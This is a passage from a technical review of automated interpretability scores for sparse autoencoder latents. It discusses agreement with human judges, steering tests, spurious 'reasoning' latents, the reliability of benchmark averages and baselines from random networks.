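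Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, did the task on the same latents, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The human scores were mostly higher. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because it suggests the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

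They also compared the human intruder scores with four automatic scores for the same 105 latents:

| Automatic score | Uses a description | Correlation with human intruder score |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

The 0.75 is a Pearson correlation, unlike the 0.83 for Claude, and differences of a few hundredths between the top three rows mean little. Fuzzing agreed with human judgement as well as the tests without descriptions did, but detection agreed much less. One likely reason is that people saw the active tokens marked, as a scorer does in fuzzing but not in detection. Detection's lower agreement matters for benchmarks because SAEBench reports a detection-type score. The figure for example embedding needs some caution because Paulo and Belrose had trained the embedding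 model further on about 300 latents that scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection. Without this training, the correlation with human scores was only 0.42.

Using intruder detection and fuzzing together can help separate poor descriptions from poor latents. If a latent scores well in intruder detection but badly in fuzzing, its description is probably the problem. If it scores badly in both, the latent itself is probably unclear.

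But a person may be able to spot an intruder without fully understanding the latent. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) called a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and thereby tell the passages apart. The 2026 version requires only that a person can tell them apart, which people can sometimes do even when a latent has several meanings.

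A latent can score high on an intruder test even if nobody could grasp it as a single idea. Suppose a latent responds equally often to two unrelated subjects, tax law and volleyball, and each test mixes four passages that activate it with one intruder that doesn't. The four activating passages will all be about one subject in an eighth of the tests, split two and two in three-eighths, and split three and one in half. An evaluator who looks for the passage that matches no other will always find the intruder in the first two cases. In the third, both the intruder and the lone activating passage match no other, so the evaluator has to guess between them and is right half the time. The expected score is 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.75.

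Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the test to examine whether a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. All five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If each latent had one meaning and were simply on or off, a judge could only guess which passage was different. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because the strong passage shows the common pattern most clearly, so one of the weak passages looks like the odd one out. Whatever the reason, most of these latents cannot both have one meaning and be simply on or off.

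### How 97.3% agreement can give a correlation of 0.74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a model on the standard task, which uses written descriptions of latents. The paper proposed a training penalty that discourages SAEs from spreading one concept over several latents, and used GPT-5-mini to score the results. To check the scores, three annotators repeated the whole procedure for 30 latents. They read passages that activated a latent, summarised the pattern in a sentence, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's 450 predictions matched the model's, but the correlation between human and model scores for the latents was only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

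The match rate is high partly because most of the predictions are easy. Jin and colleagues print one test, for a latent described as responding to words for round shapes. Nine of its 15 passages contain no such word and are about things like online trading or American football. Five contain "circular" or "round" in the sense of a shape. Only one passage, about the eleventh round of a racing series, requires any judgement. If every test had nine passages that were this easy to rule out, and people and the model always agreed on them, a 97.3% match overall would mean a 93% match on the other six.

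The correlation is lower because it depends on differences between latents' scores, which are small when nearly every latent scores well. Suppose the model makes predictions on 15 passages for each of the 30 latents, with no errors on ten latents, one error on each of another ten, and two on each of the last ten. Its average score is 14/15, or 0.93, close to the 0.92 that Jin and colleagues report for the two kinds of SAE in their check. Suppose also that an annotator disagrees with the model about one passage for each of 12 latents, four from each group. The match rate is then 97.3%, with 12 disagreements in 450 predictions.

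Each disagreement between the annotator and the model changes one latent's score by one fifteenth, and the model's scores span only two fifteenths. On latents where the model made no errors, a disagreement can only make the annotator's score lower than the model's. If the annotator does worse on half of the other eight latents and better on half, these few disagreements reorder many of the latents, and the correlation is 0.74.

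Both figures are evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because people who wrote their own made nearly the same predictions. They are weaker evidence that the latents are understandable, since an annotator could pass the printed test by searching for two words. Even if the scores had no noise, the agreement would be too coarse to confirm small differences between SAEs. For example, four of the five designs that Jin and colleagues compared had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924.

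### Do well-scored latents steer the network?

To find out whether a latent matters to the network, researchers can change it and observe the output. In steering, they push the activations along the latent's direction while the network writes:

x_steered = x + αmv

Here v is the latent's dictionary direction, m is a typical scale for the latent (such as its maximum activation), and α is the strength of the push. If the latent represents cake and the network uses it, the text should become more about cake.

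In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether those with higher autointerp scores are better for steering. The SAEs spanned three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity. The autointerp scores came from SAEBench. To measure steering, the researchers sampled 100 latents that had descriptions from each SAE and steered with each latent at several strengths. A language model then rated, from 0 to 2, how well the output expressed the described concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a very low rating on any of them keeps the score low.

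The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of the 4,005 possible pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher autointerp score also steered better. A figure of 50% would indicate no relation.

Some of this relation may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.36). The correlation was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest level (L0 of about 50), which is the closest to the SAEs of Paulo and colleagues. At an L0 of about 520, it was −0.22. Each level contained only 15 SAEs, so these figures are rough.

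Many latents have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using latents with a large effect. To find them, they amplified each latent and measured the change in the log-probability of the network's most likely next token. Selecting these latents raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between steering and autointerp scores dropped to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

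Wang and colleagues' result shows that an SAE's average autointerp score does not predict how well its most effective latents steer. The autointerp score was still averaged over a sample from the whole SAE, while the steering score now came from a selected few latents. The comparison therefore doesn't quite support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective latents, because those with higher autointerp scores might still steer better than the others in that group.

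Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared individual latents. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with and without a penalty that pushes the SAE's weights towards zero. They steered with each latent on three prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the output had moved towards the described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% (72 of 555) with the penalty, but the distribution of autointerp scores barely changed. A researcher who chose between these SAEs by their average scores would have missed the difference in steering.

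The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents usable. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 of these and excluded the 115 that did not receive a valid description from the steering test. If they had included all 115 and every one had failed, the success rate would have been 72 in 900, or 8.0%. Latents without a valid description also have no autointerp score, so they can't lower the average.

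Within each SAE, a latent's autointerp score only weakly predicted whether it would steer. The rank correlation was 0.060 without the penalty and 0.144 with it. Jedryszek and Crook see the increase as a sign that the penalty makes a latent's description match its effect more closely, but even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation in steering unexplained.

Neither study gives much reason to infer from a high score that the SAE has found something the network learned and uses. The studies don't cast much doubt on the accuracy of the descriptions, although interpretability scores and steering results are not fully independent. The steering judges looked for the described concept, so a latent with a large effect but a wrong description would have failed the steering test too.

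### Latents that appear to represent reasoning

People are most likely to read too much into a latent when its label refers to something abstract. Several research groups have reported latents for reasoning, which they found by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

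Researchers studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most activated each latent. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, even though the text still contained no reasoning.

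That range includes weak effects, since an increase of 0.2 standard deviations could count. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, were less common. In the 14 combinations that used Gemma 3 models or a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, they occurred in 23% to 66% of latents.

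For latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate each latent, and rephrased reasoning passages so that the latent would be inactive but the meaning would stay the same. It examined 248 latents and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" regardless of what followed. The test was severe because the search could try up to ten rounds and stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Latents with more modest labels might fail it too, since some high-scoring latents in the study by Tian and colleagues were inactive on most new texts about their subject.

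Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning moves the activations along one fixed direction, because of a recurring word, and along many others that depend on how the argument is phrased. In their simplified model, the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁ shrinks each latent's activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If λ/2 is 0.1, a cue of strength 1 is reduced to 0.9. If the varied part also has a total strength of 1 but is spread over 400 directions, its typical size in each is 1/√400, or 0.05, so nearly all of it is removed. Their theorem shows that the expected share of its squared strength that remains is at most about 5%. The model leaves out how SAEs learn their directions, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for the experiments rather than proof.

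These results are evidence against the description "reasoning" and against the claim that the SAE has isolated a reasoning process the network learned. They don't show that the latents are hard to understand, since "phrases that open a worked solution" is a clear idea and may be an accurate description. Ma and colleagues didn't choose the latents by autointerp score, but their selection method resembles detection with random negatives, since both favour a latent that is active on one kind of text and inactive on unrelated text. A latent that activates on the word "therefore" could pass such a test with the description "logical reasoning".

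### What activations can reveal about effects

Researchers choose latents for steering or removal using statistics such as the correlation between a latent's activation and the network's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show mathematically that such statistics do not, in general, determine what changing the latent will do.

Suppose two numbers in the network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly correlated with the output, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

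More generally, let F be the function that turns the activations at some layer into an output. Natural prompts reveal F only at the activations they produce. Let ζ be a direction in which those activations never vary, and let x₁ be one of them. Then the function

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

has the same value as F on every natural prompt, so every correlation is the same. But steering in the direction ζ has a different effect on G than on F. Observations alone cannot tell a researcher which function the network computes.

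Researchers with access to the network's weights can calculate the effect instead. Guo and colleagues take the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. They multiply it by the change that steering or removal would make, and average the result over prompts. On four language models, this method correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a latent in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit between activation and output. The linear fit did worse than guessing because it used only activations at the final token. When a latent was active only at earlier tokens, the fit predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

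In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the latent that a standard selection method ranked highest barely changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

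They did not test autointerp scores, but the limitation applies to those even more directly, because an autointerp score depends only on the text and on activations at the SAE's layer. If two networks were identical up to that layer and different afterwards, every latent would get the same score in both, even if a latent controlled the output of one and had no effect in the other. Better test passages cannot change this, so a high score alone cannot support the claim that the network uses what the latent represents.

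### What the score was designed to measure

The score was designed to measure how well a description predicts activations, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds. A latent can also be understandable without being useful for steering, for example if it affects the output only in combination with other latents or only in contexts that the steering prompts did not include. Steering is also an imperfect test, because with success rates of 6% and 13%, most latents fail it whatever their scores, which leaves little variation for any score to predict.

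Some uses of latents don't require them to affect the network's output. Wang and colleagues, for example, expect descriptions to remain valuable for filtering data. A researcher who wants to find documents about a subject needs a latent that is active on most of them and on little else, so precision and recall are the right measures for that purpose.

A feature's effect matters when its description is supposed to explain the network's behaviour. For example, a researcher could test whether OpenAI's neuron for full stops makes the network capitalise the next word by setting the neuron's activation to zero and checking whether the network still predicts a capital letter after a full stop.

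## Are the scores stable enough to rank sparse autoencoders?

Autointerp scores don't show what a network uses, but researchers could still use them to rank SAEs by how well their latents can be described, as long as repeating the test gives about the same result. An average of many unreliable scores can be reliable, so two audits from 2026 that seem to disagree about repeatability can both be right. In one, the score of a single latent often changed so much between repetitions that it was almost no help in predicting the next score. The other found that the average score of an SAE hardly changed.

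### Scoring the same latents again

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, researchers scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They mainly used two SAEs, one with 16,384 latents on the small open model Pythia-160M and one with 65,536 latents on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and varied four things:

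- **Corpus:** the Pile (a broad mixture of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or source code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** which ten passages they picked at random from the 100 that most strongly activated a latent. They made five draws.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The researchers computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the latent's description. The score is high if the passages that express it are also the ones that activate the latent most.

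To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance of a single latent's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means each latent gets the same score in every repetition. An ICC of 0 means the scores from one repetition give no information about how the latents will compare in the next. The true ICC cannot be negative, but an estimate can be if the true value is close to zero. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good.

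| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

In each cell, the value for Pythia comes first and the value for Apertus second.

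Paraphrasing a description barely changed its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scorer responded to the description's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could inflate the agreement, but agreement for Pythia stayed high (0.80 and 0.87) when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

Drawing new passages mattered far more, although the choice between draws is arbitrary. For one Pythia latent, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers concluded that the noise came from the test passages, not the descriptions. Descriptions can also differ while the score stays fairly steady. For one Apertus latent, the explainer described headings, attributed statements or assembly code, depending on the corpus, yet the simulation score stayed between 0.68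 and 0.82.

The low values for corpus are harder to interpret, because a latent that responds to source code should score differently on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, both general collections of text.

Detection was the steadiest measure overall, but not when the draw changed. It used yes-or-no answers on about ten activating and ten non-activating passages per latent, so one changed answer moved a latent's score by 0.05, about the typical difference between latents in the Pythia draws. As a result, two draws shared only about one of their ten highest-scoring latents, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists shared about nine. A researcher who picks the best-scoring latents for closer study would mostly pick different ones after a redraw.

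Fuzzing was unreliable in every test, and it was the only score that was unreliable even when only the wording changed. The researchers advise against using it on its own, but their average fuzzing scores were only slightly better than guessing. When a test barely works for any latent, most of the differences between latents are noise, so the ICC will be low. Paulo and colleagues' version of fuzzing had median scores above 0.7, and fuzzing agreed well with human judgement in Paulo and Belrose's study. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the implementation it tested, but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

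### How much depends on the design of the SAE?

The researchers also compared three SAE designs on each model. The standard design uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. A Matryoshka SAE has a nested dictionary, in which smaller groups of latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

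To compare the effect of design with the effects of the procedure, they used a variance decomposition. This treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + latent + corpus + draw + explainer + wording + design

Each term after the mean varies randomly, and the method estimates its variance. A source's share is its variance divided by the total. Design accounted for 2% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and 3% on Apertus. For detection the figures were 1% and 15%, and for fuzzing and purity they were at most 1%. Drawing new passages accounted for about half of the variance in simulation and over 60% in purity, and the corpus accounted for 60% and 46% in detection. These figures come from the paper's table. Some percentages in its text differ, so the figures are best read as approximate.

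The researchers conclude that differences between papers may reflect procedure more than design. The warning is reasonable, but design's share is small partly because of how they measured it. A latent in one SAE has no exact counterpart in another, so they could compare designs only through average scores. They tracked individual latents for the other sources, and individual scores vary much more than averages do. The published numbers fit this explanation. On Pythia, the variance of the three designs' average simulation scores is about 0.006, while the variance of a single latent's score across draws is about 0.12. The ratio of these variances is close to the ratio of the reported shares, 2% and 50%.

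A fairer comparison uses averages throughout. These are the lowest and highest average scores on Pythia:

| Averages compared | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Three designs | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.657 to 0.678 |
| Four corpora | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.655 to 0.688 |
| Five draws | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.611 to 0.629 |

By this measure, an SAE's design affects its score about as much as the corpus does. The ranking of designs also depends on which score is used, with the standard SAE first in simulation and the Matryoshka SAE first in detection.

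On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70, well above the 0.62 for the other two designs. But the same SAE averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment and 0.70 in the wording experiment, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. So the gap between designs could come from which latents each experiment included.

Three SAEs per model are also too few to show how much designs differ in general. The researchers studied one layer of each model with one scorer, and they don't claim that their results extend to other layers, scorers or designs.

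### Rerunning a benchmark on one SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the average scores that researchers use to rank SAEs. He ran SAEBench five times on an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed, so each run scored a new sample of 1,000 latents with the same explainer and scorer. Across the five runs, the autointerp score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

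From this he calculated the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that a researcher has scored once each. If s is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With a precisely known s, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs would fall within 1.96 times that value. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin used the corresponding value from the t-distribution, 2.776:

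smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s ≈ 0.016

The standard deviation was 0.003 or 0.004 on three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run on the first SAE, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, so much of that SAE's noise came from which latents the benchmark sampled. The reduction was smaller or absent on the other three.

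Under Chanin's formula, repeating the test lowers the threshold to about 0.009 with three runs per SAE and about 0.006 with five, although the rounded multipliers in his text are lower than those the formula gives. Repetition is also cheap, since he spent only about $30 on language-model fees for the autointerp part of his study of four SAEs.

### Why averages are steadier than single scores

Suppose the latents of an SAE have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is then

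0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2

which most researchers would call poor. Two measurements of the same latent typically differ by about 0.14, nearly three times the standard deviation of the true scores.

Suppose a benchmark samples 1,000 of these latents. The standard deviation of a single measured score, from true differences and noise together, is √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.112, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.112 / √1000, or 0.0035. That is close to what Chanin measured, even though the individual scores are about as unreliable as the detection scores were when the draw changed.

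Chanin's own results show a similar effect of sample size. On an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the standard deviation was 0.003 with 1,000 latents per run and 0.010 with 200. In theory, it should increase by a factor of √5, to about 0.007. The agreement is rough, but the 0.010 figure comes from only three runs.

Averaging over latents removes only errors that are independent from one latent to the next. With about 240 latents, independent errors would move the average simulation score on Pythia by only about 0.02 between draws, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. On Apertus it ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the two models' averages had a correlation of 0.995 across the five draws. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all the latents together. For example, the same random seed might have picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 passages.

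This shared shift also lowers the ICC, because it counts as variation within each latent. But the published means and standard deviations suggest that removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia from about zero to only about 0.12.

Even a stable average score may not be enough to rank two SAE designs. Suppose their true averages are 0.832 and 0.834, and retraining an SAE of either design with a new seed typically moves its average by 0.006. Adding the scoring noise of 0.0035 gives each SAE's average a standard deviation of about 0.007. A researcher who trains one SAE of each design should expect a difference of up to 0.02 by chance, ten times the true difference. Scoring more latents would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from training. The researcher would have to train more than 90 SAEs of each design to distinguish a difference of 0.002 from noise.

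### Telling similar SAEs apart

Chanin tested how well the benchmark's scores distinguish between SAEs. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents per token, and scored each at many points during training. The autointerp score rose as training went on, as a measure of quality should.

He then divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by how much one SAE's score typically fluctuated between checkpoints after he removed its overall trend. This signal-to-noise ratio was 1.8 for autointerp, 14.2 for reconstruction error, and between 5.4 and 6.6 for *sae-probes*, which tests how well a few latents can classify text.

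If both the differences and the noise follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.8 would put a random pair of SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Chanin's claim that choosing the better SAE from one checkpoint is roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less therefore seems too pessimistic for autointerp. But Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, so we can't tell whether the order would stay the same after retraining.

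For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in the number of nested groups used at each training step, with three seeds per variant. Differences between variants accounted for 16% of the variance in autointerp scores, differences between seeds for 11%, and changes between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 10% about 2% of the time, so Chanin treats 16% as weak evidence of a real difference. The best-scoring variant was not the same for all three seeds.

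These figures may understate how well the score separates variants, because the changes between checkpoints include real improvement during training. Still, a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have picked the wrong one as the best.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Autointerp scores changed moderately but with no consistent trend, and SAEs trained on less data often scored higher. This need not conflict with the steady rise that Chanin saw during training, because Chanin's early checkpoints had gone through fewer training steps as well as less data, while Ghosh and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed.

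The latents depended much more on the amount of training data than the scores did. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched one learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Similar autointerp scores therefore don't mean that two SAEs have found the same latents.

A score can separate SAEs reliably and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked several other SAEBench scores for this by generating synthetic activations from a known set of features and testing whether SAEs that recovered more of those features scored higher. He couldn't do this for autointerp because synthetic activations don't come from text, so an explainer would have nothing to read.

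He did find one kind of damage that doesn't affect the autointerp score. When he shuffled the dictionary directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, the SAE could no longer reconstruct the network's activations properly, but the score stayed at 0.790. The encoder was unchanged, so every latent was active on the same text as before.

### What a difference between two SAEs can support

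These estimates apply to SAEBench's autointerp score, with 1,000 latents per SAE and the same corpus, explainer and scorer for both.

A difference of 0.01 is below Chanin's threshold of 0.016, so a single run of each SAE doesn't show which is better. The benchmark tests each latent on 14 passages, so this difference amounts to one more correct answer for every seven latents. With five runs per SAE, it would probably reflect a real difference between those two SAEs, but it would still be weak evidence about their designs because retraining could reverse it.

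A difference of 0.03 is almost twice the threshold and is good evidence that one SAE has a higher average score than the other. To attribute the difference to the SAEs' design, a researcher would need to train several SAEs of each kind and match them for L0 and dictionary size. If 200 latents were scored instead of 1,000, the threshold would be at least 0.039, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

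**A difference of 0.10** is far too large to be noise from sampling latents. It is about the gap Chanin found, in a smaller version of the test, between a trained SAE (0.790) and one with random weights and the same L0 (0.694). But even 0.10 may mean little between two papers that used different procedures, since changing the corpus alone moved the average simulation score on Pythia by 0.14. It also means little between two individual latents, where it amounts to only one or two answers out of 14.

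## What happens when the network being interpreted is random?

SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get automated interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on real language models. Tests for something specific a network should have learned, such as the positions of pieces on a chessboard, separate trained networks from random ones much more clearly.

### Shuffled weights in a one-layer network

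In an early comparison from 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their learned arrangement.

Many of the resulting latents were single-token latents, active on only one or very few tokens in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of the rest. In the trained network, by contrast, they had found latents for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which cover many tokens.

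An average autointerp score can hide this difference, because single-token latents are easy to describe. Suppose 70% of an SAE's latents are single-token latents with an AUROC of 0.95, and the other 30% make no sense and score 0.55. The average is 0.83, the same as for an SAE whose latents all score 0.83.

The network in this test was also very shallow. A deeper network mixes information between tokens repeatedly, and with random weights this might scramble the activations until no latent is easy to describe. The experiment could not show whether this happens.

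### Networks that play board games

Nobody has a full list of the features that a network trained on ordinary text should have learned. Board games come closer to providing one. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, one trained on chess transcripts and one on Othello transcripts. The transcripts list the moves but never show the board. The chess network still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier researchers had recovered the position of the pieces from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations and correct answers.

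The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They then checked the latents against facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 facts of this kind (12 types of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. They used two measures:

- Coverage takes the latent that best predicts each fact, measures its F1, and averages over all the facts.
- Reconstruction tests whether the latents together reveal the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with a precision of at least 0.95. They predicted the boards in another 1,000 games from those latents and computed the F1 of the predictions.

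For comparison, they trained SAEs on a network with the same architecture and random weights. These are the best results of each kind:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

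The gap is enormous, especially in reconstruction, and it is good evidence that the SAEs found something that the trained networks had learned. But the random chess network did well on some other facts about the game:

| Fact about the player to move | Coverage, random network | Coverage, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Still has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Still has both bishops | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Could give check with the next move | 0.52 | 0.54 |
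| Can capture en passant | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Karvonen and colleagues explain that a random network can score well on facts that correlate with the move number or the notation. For example, a player is less likely to have a queen late in the game, and the transcript numbers its moves.

F1 can also be high simply because a fact is common. If a fact is true in a share p of positions, a latent that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Such a latent would score 0.93 for the queen if players still had one in 87% of positions, and 0.52 for a possible check if one were available in 35%. A linear probe on the random network scored only 0.19 for possible checks, so the 0.52 probably comes from a latent that is active much of the time and doesn't detect checks.

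The random network's low score for being in check is more surprising, because the transcripts mark a check with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", only a few characters before the point where the researchers read the activations. In the trained network, one latent detected check perfectly. In the random network, the best latent scored 0.13 and the linear probe scored zero.

Even with a known list of facts, the researchers had to exclude those that were easy to guess. They did not count pieces on their starting squares, because the number of moves played so far is enough to give a good idea of which pieces are still there. The first layer of the trained chess network holds very little information about the board. An SAE trained on that layer had a reconstruction score of 0.01, but the score rose to 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares.

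These results don't show what autointerp scores the random chess network would have received. A latent that is active on the number of the fifth move is almost useless for reconstructing the board, but an explainer could describe it perfectly.

### Five versions of the same language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored latents from random language models. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each, which differ in their weights and embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer).

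| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, matched to the trained weights | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, matched to the trained weights | Random, matched to the trained embeddings |
| Step-0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
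| Noise-input control | Trained | A fresh random vector each time a token occurs |

Heap and colleagues re-randomised a model by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. They matched the mean and variance because training can change the typical size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The step-0 version, which Pythia's developers published along with the finished models, has weights of the size they had before training.

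On several measures, the re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did. The difference was clearest in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. Comparing a trained network only with its step-0 version may therefore measure the effects of both weight size and learning.

The noise-input control keeps the trained weights but gives the network a new random vector each time a token such as "the" appears. The activations then carry no consistent information about the text, so no description of the text should predict them. Heap and colleagues therefore expected scores at the level of guessing.

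Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens each, with one at every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of Pythia-1B and every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 262,144 latents for Pythia-6.9B. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, and computed the AUROC for fuzzing.

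### How close were the scores?

At every model size, the random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise-input control. Heap and colleagues concluded that fuzzing scores do not meaningfully distinguish trained from random transformers.

Scoring closer to the trained model than to the control is a low bar for the random versions, since the control's latents should be impossible to describe. The control is still useful because it shows that the method doesn't give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues report individual scores for some randomly sampled latents of Pythia-6.9B. Five latents from the early layers of the control average 0.51, which is almost exactly chance. In the trained model, ten latents from layers 0 to 16 average 0.92, and six from layers 20 to 28 average 0.75. The random versions could therefore have scored much lower than they did.

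The printed scores also show roughly how small a gap the experiment could detect. Within a layer, the trained latents' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08. The average of 100 such scores has a standard error of 0.008, so the averages for two SAEs could differ by about 0.02 by chance. Scores described as "similar" could therefore hide a gap of that size at any one layer, although a gap that appeared consistently across layers and model sizes would be easier to detect.

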